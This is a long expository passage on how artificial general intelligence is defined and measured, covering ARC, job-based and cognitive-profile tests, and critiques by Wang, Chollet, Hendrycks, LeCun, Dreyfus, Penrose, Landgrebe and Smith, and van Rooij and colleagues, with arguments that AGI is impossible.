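AIXI would need unlimited computing power, whereas Pei Wang considers limits essential to intelligence. Fletcher and Khan quote his definition of intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while it has "insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system can't store an answer to every question or try every possibility, so it has to rely on what it has learned and revise that as it goes. A calculator is not intelligent by this definition, however fast it is, because it never adapts.

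Legg and Hutter rejected Wang's condition about resources as either superfluous or wrong. They argued that if every real machine has limited resources, a definition need not mention them, and that it would be odd to call a computer unintelligent because it was vastly more powerful. They added that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent because its brain was smaller. Their argument is convincing if the question is what a machine can achieve. Wang's condition is more useful to someone deciding what to build, because it excludes designs that would work only with unlimited time. His definition describes a kind of system but does not say when AGI has been achieved, because it sets no threshold and does not compare machines with people.

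François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, his formula divides the difficulty of generalising to a task by the prior knowledge and experience the system needed, then averages the result over many tasks. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. They would score equally on a test of skill, but Chollet would rate the quicker learner far higher. He argued that developers can achieve high skill at a known task by using enough data, so skill alone is weak evidence that a system can handle anything new.

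Chollet designed a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test for this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns one grid into the other, for example by filling in each closed shape. The test-taker must then apply the rule to a new grid and produce the whole resulting grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, and the organisers keep the final test puzzles secret, so memorising answers does not help. Solvers need little knowledge beyond what young children have, such as an understanding of objects, numbers and symmetry.

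The designers have since released two harder versions. They aimed ARC-AGI-2 (2025) at systems that had beaten the original puzzles with large amounts of computing. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) reports that such systems scored in the low single digits on the new puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 (2026) has no example pairs. According to the AGI Society, a system enters an unfamiliar environment without instructions and has to explore to work out what the goal is and how things behave. The testers also compare the number of actions it takes with the number people take. This comparison is closer to Chollet's definition than the share of puzzles solved, because it measures how quickly the system learns.

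ARC compares machines with ordinary people on puzzles that people find easy. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, cautions that a system could saturate ARC-AGI-3 without being AGI. GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated it in September 2026, in one of two test set-ups. Chollet's criterion is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu object to all tests of performance because a score mixes a system's capacity with its exposure to similar material. Nobody thinks an adult unintelligent for failing questions about an unfamiliar subject, and a machine may score low for the same reason. It may also score high only because the answers were in its training data. ARC's secret puzzles reduce this problem but do not remove it, because developers can train a system on thousands of similar puzzles and the score does not account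 for that training. Chollet's formula does account for prior experience, so an ARC score only partly measures what he defined.

### Doing people's jobs

Nils Nilsson's employment test of 2005 uses paid jobs instead of puzzles. It measures progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson wanted a general system that people could teach, much as they train a new employee, rather than a separate program for every job. But the fraction does not distinguish the two approaches, because a thousand programs that each do one job get the same score as a single system that has learned all thousand jobs.

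OpenAI's charter sets a stricter standard than Nilsson's because it requires machines to outperform people, not just do an acceptable job, but it requires this only for most economically valuable work. No human meets this standard, since nobody is better than other people at most kinds of work. An exact copy of one person's mind might therefore fail to be AGI by OpenAI's definition, even though it would have human-level intelligence.

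Other thresholds for work vary widely. Fletcher and Khan describe the "Economic Turing Test" of Anthropic's Ben Mann, which an AI agent passes if it does a job and the employer then hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would say that transformative AI had arrived once AI could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Because of the weighting, AI could do most jobs and still fall short. For example, in an economy of nine clerks who earn $40,000 each and one surgeon who earns $400,000, a machine that could replace all the clerks would fail, because their jobs are 90% of the total but account for only 47% of the pay. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, cites a higher threshold, common in forecasting, under which AI must be able to automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not employers actually do so.

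It makes sense to specify a year when defining AGI as outperforming people at most valuable work, because the work people do changes as machines take over some tasks and people move to others. In 1800 most of the world's workers were farmers, so self-driving farm machines would have gone a long way toward meeting that definition.

A more basic objection is that economic value is not a mental ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. An employer may also replace a worker with a machine that is worse but cheaper. Defenders of these definitions can reply that AGI matters to most people mainly because of what it would do to their work, so it makes sense to measure that effect directly. This is a good reason to forecast the automation of work, but it doesn't make the forecast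 a measurement of intelligence.

Some tests use a few demanding tasks to represent many others. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should be able to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Another proposal is for a robot to enrol at a university and earn a degree. According to the AGI Society, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and agreed to treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Such lists are easy to apply, but developers can work specifically on the tasks once a list is famous.

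### Matching a human profile

Several researchers compare a machine's mental abilities with a person's, because people can have general intelligence without having a job. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a grid for classifying AI systems. Its "Competent" level matches most earlier ideas of AGI, but they did not list the tasks a system would have to master.

Hendrycks and colleagues define an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which test results tend to go together in people. One version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities and used the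 rest to define ten for machines. Each is worth 10% of the total, and 100% means AGI. They applied the scheme to OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | Examples | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Finding typos, writing a paragraph | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4% | 10% |
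| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule behind a pattern, planning a trip | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a list and then reversing it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Describing a picture, rotating a shape mentally | 0% | 4% |
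| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, judging which note is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, copying and reacting quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Both models scored zero on avoiding invented facts. One sample question asks for Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice, and other weights would give different totals. The tests are also in English and tied to particular cultures. In 2007, Legg and Hutter had raised a deeper worry about giving human tests to machines. Such tests assume that the test-taker is not just a collection of programs for answering test questions. This is true of people, so a good score is evidence of their other abilities. A machine could get a respectable score and be nearly useless at everything else.

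Legg nonetheless co-wrote *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's 2026 successor to its grid, and the paper relies on comparisons with people. It divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list overlaps with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, but it doesn't include mathematics as a separate faculty, for example, and it leaves speed to be measured separately because speed depends partly on hardware.

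Under one proposal, evaluators would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would report what percentage of the people the machine outperformed on each of ten faculties. To guard against memorised answers, the tasks should be private and a third party should check them. A machine above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. The proposal does not set either level as the threshold for AGI. Evaluators could not have applied it in full when it was published, because good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition did not yet exist.

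Hendrycks and colleagues and the DeepMind team also disagree about whether a model's tools count as part of the machine. For example, a language model might keep no memories of its own but be able to search a file of notes from earlier conversations. The DeepMind team would test the whole system, including built-in tools, and count what it achieved. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they hide a real weakness, because looking up facts in a database is not the same as learning from experience. The difference would matter in work that takes weeks, where a person gradually gets better at the job and a system that only rereads its notes may not.

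### What an average hides

GPT-5's total of 57% includes two perfect scores and a zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores alongside it. In their example, a system scores 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage. It would match an educated adult in every other respect but have a form of amnesia, and would have to relearn its user's circumstances in each conversation.

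Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to build this concern into the total itself. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness. Fourati replaced it with a family of averages that do so to different degrees:

AGI(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities, each as a percentage of full marks, and p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the nth root. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more heavily. For GPT-5, Fourati got 58% at p = 1 (a point more than Hendrycks and colleagues), 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0 and 0% at p = −1. His final measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for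 GPT-4.

These lower figures are less reliable than they look because they depend heavily on one score, GPT-5's zero for memory storage. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaced that zero with a tiny positive number, which gave 16%. Using 1% instead would have given about 39%. Fourati also imagined a successor that differed from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher, at 60%, but its geometric mean would rise to about 54%, making a gain in one ability look like a large step toward AGI.

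Strict averages also give the wrong answer for some people. A blind person would score close to zero for visual processing, and the geometric mean would greatly lower their total, even though blindness does not deprive anyone of general intelligence. Whether a weakness is disqualifying depends on which ability is weak and what the system could do to get around it. No formula that treats all ten abilities alike can account for this, so the profile of scores is more informative than any of the averages.

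### One system, several verdicts

Aguilera Briones tested the definitions on the claim, common between 2023 and 2025, that language models were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The table applies the definitions to models from those years, and later models would get different results.

| Definition | Comparison | Threshold | Result for models of 2023–2025 |
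|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at many mental tasks | A well-educated adult | Whatever the speaker counts as many | Passes |
| Legg and Hutter | None | None | Nobody can compute the score |
| Chollet, using ARC-AGI-2 | Ordinary people | No easy human task is left that AI finds hard | Fails, with 24% for the best 2025 competition entry |
| OpenAI's charter | Human workers | Better at most valuable work | Unknown without evidence about jobs |
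| Morris and colleagues | Skilled adults | At least the median on most tasks | Fails, at the "Emerging" level |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | 100% across ten abilities | Fails, with 57% for GPT-5 |

The popular claim and the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues both compare a machine with a well-educated adult, but they reach opposite results. The popular claim requires the machine to beat the adult only on tasks that the speaker selects, perhaps after seeing what the machine can do. Hendrycks and colleagues fixed the abilities in advance and required the machine to match the adult on all of them. The popular claim is therefore easier to satisfy, though the comparison with an educated adult makes it seem just as demanding.

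The definitions can also give different results for the same person or system. A bright ten-year-old learns unfamiliar games quickly and would do well by Chollet's standard, but could do very few paid jobs. A company might train a system on detailed records of every existing occupation and then stop further learning. The system might meet OpenAI's definition when released but fail Wang's, because it could not adapt to an occupation that appeared the following year.

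Subasioglu and Subasioglu would not count a system as AGI, even if it passed every test in the table, unless it worked in the right way. They distinguish human-level intelligence, which is thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which is thinking by similar processes. They define human-like intelligence by features of a system's design, such as combining information from several senses and reorganising its knowledge without retraining. They object to performance definitions mainly because these give researchers no guidance on what to build. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's definition, but less so of the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, which directed attention to memory storage. The criticism also gives no reason to deny that a machine with a very different design is generally intelligent.

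### Can more evidence settle the question?

Aguilera Briones thinks more evidence about capabilities will not by itself end the dispute, because the leading definitions measure different quantities. A researcher who finds that a new model has an excellent memory learns how it fits part of the profile proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, but not whether that profile is the right standard. He compares "intelligence" with words such as "art" and "democracy", which express approval as well as describing something. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how to apply such words because they value different things.

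He therefore proposes that governments and other institutions examine a definition before they rely on it. They would grade it high, partial or low on five points: whether it can be tested, requires breadth, is explicit about autonomy, specifies the comparison, and stays stable over time. None of the definitions he graded was high on all five. The popular definition of AGI as beating people at many tasks, which is the easiest to use to support an announcement that AGI has arrived, was low on four. Institutions would also record who wrote the definition, who would profit from a particular verdict, who certifies it and who can change it. He worries that countries that build no leading AI systems will regulate by definitions imported from the companies that do.

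Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and awarded the grades himself, and he acknowledges that others still need to test whether they would award the same grades. Even without the grades, the table of verdicts is enough to support his main point, that two people can accept the same test results and disagree about whether a system is AGI.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, is less troubled by the vagueness. He argues that a destination can be clear from afar and vague close up. A driver 300 miles from London knows which way to go without knowing exactly where London begins. That question becomes hard only in the suburbs, when the driver has nearly arrived. On this view, disagreement about whether a system is AGI does not show that the goal was meaningless, and may even be a sign that developers are getting close to it.

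The history partly supports Irving. Deep Blue, in 1997, would have failed every definition in this section that has a threshold. It would have needed new programming to play a game with slightly different rules, and it could not have done a job or matched an adult's range of abilities. Nobody needed a precise definition to see that it was not AGI. The definitions began to give conflicting results only when language models could do a wide range of tasks, as one would expect near a vague boundary.

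The comparison with a city works less well for choosing a route. Someone who accepts Chollet's definition will look for systems that learn from very little data, while someone who accepts OpenAI's can reasonably collect as much data as possible about every kind of work. Supporters of the two approaches disagreed about the direction of research long before anyone was close to AGI. They shared only the rough goal of a machine with far broader abilities than Deep Blue.

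Irving's image also suggests a limit to Aguilera Briones's argument. More evidence cannot establish which definition is correct, but it could make the choice less important. A machine that could do nearly any job, learned unfamiliar games faster than people and had no weak abilities would meet every definition in the table. Those who require human-like processes or consciousness could still refuse to call it AGI. Most of the others would accept that AGI had arrived, though they would disagree about when.

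The date of AGI's arrival matters mainly when something depends on it, as Microsoft's rights once did, and Aguilera Briones is concerned with such cases. He accepts that researchers can study how AI systems behave and what risks they pose without deciding whether to call them AGI. A legislature that wanted a law to take effect when AGI arrived would have to choose a test, a threshold and someone to apply them. It could then leave the term out of the law.

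## Are there sound arguments that AGI is incoherent or impossible?

None of the well-known arguments shows that AGI is incoherent or impossible. Several do rule out something more ambitious, such as a machine that could learn anything, but their conclusions about AGI depend on wrongly equating the two. John Searle's Chinese Room is a different kind of argument, because it concerns what a machine understands rather than what it can do.

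### No free lunch

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has claimed that no intelligence is general. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s, are a mathematical counterpart to her claim. Under these theorems, no learning method beats any other on average over all possible worlds, if every world counts equally.

Suppose a light is either on or off each evening, and a learner sees the first two evenings and has to predict the third. Each evening can go two ways, so there are eight possible worlds. One learner, the repeater, predicts that the third evening will be like the second. Another, the reverser, predicts the opposite. For each way the first two evenings can go, the light is on the third evening in one world and off in another, so the repeater, the reverser and a learner with any other rule are each right in four of the eight worlds.

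The repeater and the reverser tie only because the eight worlds are treated as equally likely. Suppose instead that lights tend to stay as they are. The worlds where the light is always on or always off each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six have a probability of 1/12 each. The repeater is now right with a probability of 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3, and the reverser with a probability of only 1/3. Researchers call a learner's built-in assumptions about which worlds are likely its inductive bias. The repeater does better here because its inductive bias fits these probabilities.

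Counting all worlds equally means assuming that the past is no guide to the future. Nearly every possible sequence of a thousand evenings looks like random coin tosses, and nobody could learn anything from it. The theorem therefore shows that no machine can learn well in every conceivable world, but hardly anyone means that by AGI. Most definitions require only that a machine do the tasks that people do, in the world they live in. Even Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, which covers every computable environment, gives simple environments far more weight than complex ones, so it does not meet the theorem's premise either.

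### Are people general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make a more interesting argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, starting from the claim that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. One of the paper's four authors is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and long led Meta's AI research.

On their account, evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and seeing. These tasks are easy for people and chess is hard, while the reverse is true for computers, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, loses to programs that are not especially difficult to write, so he is good at chess only by comparison with other people. People are also bad at finding their way by echo, as bats do. In this view, people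 think of their intelligence as general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that AGI is either self-contradictory or unachievable. If it means matching human abilities, it isn't general. If it means being able to do anything computable, no machine with finite resources could achieve it, because dividing energy among infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each.

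Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind argued against Yann LeCun on X in December 2025, calling brains "extremely general". "Yann is just plain incorrect here," he wrote, accusing LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's term for success across all computable environments. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis argued that a brain is general in the way a Turing machine (the theoretical model of a computer) is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

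LeCun and his co-authors reply that nobody has enough time, memory or data. A simple calculation supports this. A ten-by-ten grid of black or white squares can form 2¹⁰⁰ pictures, or about 10³⁰. There are 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ ways to sort those pictures into two classes. A memory of 10¹⁵ bits could distinguish at most 2 to the power 10¹⁵ of these ways, and this is a negligible fraction, as it would be for any machine that anyone could build.

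Hassabis's comparison also doesn't establish general intelligence. A home computer from the 1980s could run any program if it had unlimited time and memory, but nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. People want a general intelligence to learn many different things within realistic limits.

But neither point makes AGI incoherent. A general store doesn't sell everything, but it sells a wider range of goods than a shoe shop. If "general" means broad, then people are general compared with Deep Blue, and a machine with human breadth would be too. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are only arguing about a word, and reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. They may be right that "general" encourages people to overestimate themselves, but that would be a reason to rename the goal and wouldn't show that it is unreachable.

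The argument about divided energy is weaker still, because skills overlap. Someone who learns to read once can use that skill in law, cookery and chemistry. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share a structure, but point out that it can also do harm when the tasks compete for the same capacity. They expect a system that handles both protein folding and laundry to do worse at each than a specialized system. This is plausible, but a machine could do worse than specialized systems at every task and still match people.

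Their substitute, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills, much as François Chollet would. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. Superhuman adaptable intelligence is in most respects harder to reach than AGI, because a machine must surpass people at every task they can do, not just equal them. Anyone who thinks it is feasible therefore has no reason to think AGI is impossible.

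### General at which tasks?

Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026) makes the charge of incoherence more exact. It defines AGI as a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. The agent must do well on most tasks, adapt quickly, transfer what it learns, combine its skills and tolerate small changes, among other requirements. Majumdar concludes that "this system is AGI" is undefined rather than false when the other parts of the relation are left out.

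The central proof starts with any agent that does one task well and another badly. The agent can meet the standard if only the first task ever comes up, but it fails if only the second does. The agent is the same in both cases, so whether it is AGI depends on the mix of tasks.

That is correct, and a good reason to distrust announcements that don't mention any tasks. It does not make the idea incoherent, because people can supply the missing parts. The claim that a watch is waterproof is true or false once the watchmaker states a depth. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues list their ten abilities, and forecasters can specify which year's occupations they mean. Majumdar also calls predictions about when AGI will arrive a category error, but his argument applies only to forecasters who don't define what they are forecasting.

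Two of his other results are weaker than he presents them. One is the abstract's claim that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can stop an agent from qualifying as AGI. His theorem requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. An agent that is allowed to fail 5% of the time and currently never fails would still qualify if tasks it can't do came to make up 1% of the total. It would stop qualifying only if they exceeded 5%. Only an agent already close to the limit is as fragile as the abstract suggests.

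Majumdar also argues that no computer program could correctly determine, for every agent, whether it is AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide, for all other programs, any non-trivial question about what they do. But the theorem concerns programs that may run forever, while his agents have fixed budgets. With a time limit and a finite list of tasks, an evaluator could in principle run the agent on every task and count its successes. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a perfect test for all programs, so an evaluator could still gather good evidence about a particular one.

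### Know-how and rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began attacking AI in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and expanded his case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He held that human skill rests on know-how that nobody can write down. A learner driver may follow a rule such as "change up at ten miles an hour", but an experienced driver listens to the engine, feels the hill and changes gear without consulting any rule. Adding more rules wouldn't help, he argued, because each one would need a further rule to determine when it applies. People escape this regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing make some things in a situation stand out as relevant. Dreyfus concluded that computers could not have human intelligence because they have only explicit facts and rules.

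He was largely right about the programs he criticised. The expert systems of the 1980s failed much as he would have predicted, because they lacked common sense.

The premise about computers is the weak one. Alan Turing addressed it in 1950, when he distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop at red lights", from laws of behaviour, which describe how a body or machine works whether or not it consults any rule. A computer has to follow exact rules for arithmetic, but its program need not contain a rule about traffic lights. Engineers train a neural network by giving it examples, and the training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs improve. The network often acquires a skill that no one can state as rules.

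Dreyfus anticipated this in a 1988 essay with his brother Stuart, where he allowed that neural networks might avoid the problem of explicit rules. But the brothers doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it also had human needs and emotions and a body like ours. This is an empirical claim about what training can achieve, and language models are evidence against it. They have no bodies, yet they usually pick out what matters in a conversation or a legal document. Dreyfus's argument is still a reason to expect difficulty with physical skills, but it doesn't prove that AGI is impossible.

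### Gödel's theorem

In 1961, the philosopher John Lucas tried to show that no machine could equal a human mind even in arithmetic. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Both men relied on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. It applies to any system of axioms and rules that a computer could work through, as long as the system includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. For each such system, Gödel showed how to construct a true sentence, G, that the system cannot prove. Roughly, G states that the system can't prove G.

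The argument then runs as follows:

1. If a human mathematician's mind is a machine, some formal system proves exactly what the mathematician can come to know.
2. That system cannot prove its own sentence G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can know something that the system can't prove, and the mind is not that machine.

The problem is in the third step. Gödel's theorem shows only that G is true if the system is consistent. The system can prove this conditional itself. To assert G, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. That may be easy for a simple system, but one that captured everything a person could know about mathematics would be too complicated for anyone to rule out a hidden contradiction. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection early on. Penrose replied that mathematicians can trust their carefully considered beliefs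 to be consistent, but eminent mathematicians have held inconsistent ones. Gottlob Frege, for example, built his account of arithmetic on axioms that turned out to contradict each other.

In 1962, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" as a counterexample. Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. No one would infer from this limit that he is less intelligent than his readers. Gödel's sentence likewise shows that each formal system has a limit, but it doesn't show that people have none.

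Even if the argument were sound, it would have little bearing on AGI as most companies define it. It would show that human mathematical insight goes beyond computation, a conclusion that led Penrose to look for unknown physics in the brain. A machine without that insight might still do most human jobs, or prove more theorems than any person.

### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the boldest recent claim, that no machine will ever achieve AGI. They set it out in a 2022 book and defended it against critics in October 2026. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, do not suppose that the mind is anything but physical. Their argument is about mathematics:

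1. A computer can only run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, an organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of such a system as a whole.
4. So no computer can reproduce what the system does.

The third premise depends on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so a large crowd of gamblers who start with $100 each will have about $265 on average after twenty rounds, but a few lucky players account for the gains. A typical gambler wins ten rounds and loses ten, and ends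 up with 100 × 1.5¹⁰ × 0.6¹⁰, or about $35.

Machine learning similarly relies on a system's average error on past data to predict its average error in use. This prediction is reliable only if the past data and the data met in use come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing new kinds of situations, so good results in training don't guarantee good results in use.

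Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee, but people have none either. They say themselves that the human brain responds adequately to such processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. If brains can do this without a complete model of the world, they need a further reason why a machine would require one. Evolution produced brains without a mathematical model of anything. Peters's gamble is a non-ergodic process, yet a page of arithmetic describes it perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith answer that real complex systems lack such regularities, but people could not cope with the world if it had no regularities they could use.

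Some critics of Landgrebe and Smith argue from simulation. They cite the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a suitable computer can simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. This is a strong objection to building AGI by simulating a brain, but it doesn't establish their conclusion that AGI is impossible. Other ways of building it might work, and mathematics may still be able to describe a system that people can't measure. They add that even a perfect simulation of a brain would reproduce only one course of events and could not forecast an open environment, but a simulated person would not have to forecast the world any better than people do.

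They are more careful about benchmarks. They list many flaws and cite OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of 138 programming problems it audited had defective tests or descriptions, but they accept that a flawed benchmark does not show that an ability is missing. Some of these flaws lowered the machines' scores, because the tests rejected correct solutions. They also predict that machines will fail on symbol sequences absent from their training material. Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted a central conjecture of computer science with a proof that had not existed before.

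### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that thinking may be a form of computation, which Lucas and Penrose deny. They say AGI is possible in principle, but claim to prove that nobody can produce it in practice by training a system on human data, because the resources required would be astronomical.

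They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, in far better conditions than any real one. She has unlimited access to perfect examples of human behaviour, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no larger than her computer's memory that satisfies:

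Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, whose description is at most n bits long.
- A(s) is what her program A does in that situation.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s.
- |B_s| / |B| is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random.
- ε(n) is the margin by which she must beat chance. It may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

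The standard looks very low. If ten of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time. For situations of n = 100 bits, a margin of 1/n² above chance would raise the required success rate to only 1.01%. Her method also doesn't have to work every time, as long as its probability of success is not negligible.

The proof connects her task to an abstract problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, one receives samples that each consist of a string of bits and a yes-or-no label, along with a promise that one of two things is true. Either some small, fast program predicts the labels perfectly, or no small program predicts them appreciably better than a coin toss. The problem is to find out which. Van Rooij and colleagues reason by contradiction:

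1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run her method on the samples several times, and test each resulting program on fresh samples.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect predictor exists. If not, none does.
5. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But that problem is intractable, so she can't have such a method.

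### The assumption behind the proof

The last step depends on Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, which proved that learning small programs is NP-hard under randomised reductions. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A fast method for a problem that is NP-hard in this sense would give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so the intractability result is conditional. A proof would also settle the question of P versus NP, by showing that some problems with quickly checkable solutions cannot be solved quickly. That question remains open, and *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a blog post from before the events of October 2026, reports that researchers lacked even a viable approach to it.

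In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. The problem is to choose true or false for each variable so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves three of the variables. The new algorithm is faster than the hypothesis allowed, but not fast enough to prove that P equals NP, which would require the time to grow no faster than some fixed power of n. For example, an algorithm that took 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis, but with 10,000 variables it would need about 10³⁰ steps, whereas one that took n³ steps would need 10¹².

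The refutation thus does not refute the assumption behind the proof, but it weakens van Rooij and colleagues' inference from the proof that scaling up to human-level situations would take "astronomical" resources. NP-hardness alone implies only that the resources needed would grow faster than any fixed power of n, and that growth might still be slow. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the usual reason to expect much faster growth.

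### What the proof leaves out

The more serious difficulty is that the word "distribution" changes meaning between the problem and the proof, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr. Ingenia, her samples come from human behaviour. In the proof, they may come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Step 2 depends on this broader meaning, because the strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance have nothing to do with people. A method that works on human behaviour might be useless on them, in which case step 3 fails.

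Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so the same proof would show that computers can't learn to classify photographs from ImageNet, although they have done so since 2012. It would even show that they can't learn to tell bright images from dark ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one logic puzzle hard because logic puzzles in general are hard. A computer can quickly solve a SAT puzzle, for example, if every condition in it involves only two variables.

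Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of the game, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. A learner whose inductive bias suits this structure could succeed where a method for arbitrary data would fail, just as the repeater beats the reverser when lights tend to stay as they are. Children are evidence that such a bias exists, because they learn human behaviour from examples in less than twenty years, though with brains that evolved to do so.

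One could try to repair the argument by finding a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. For example, people with pencil and paper can carry out complicated algorithms, including codes designed so that nobody can predict the output without the key. Guerzhoy answers that the learning problem may become much easier if the examples include the intermediate steps written on the paper. If the examples leave those steps out, the problem is hard but artificial, and failing to guess the output of a secret code is not a defect in an AI.

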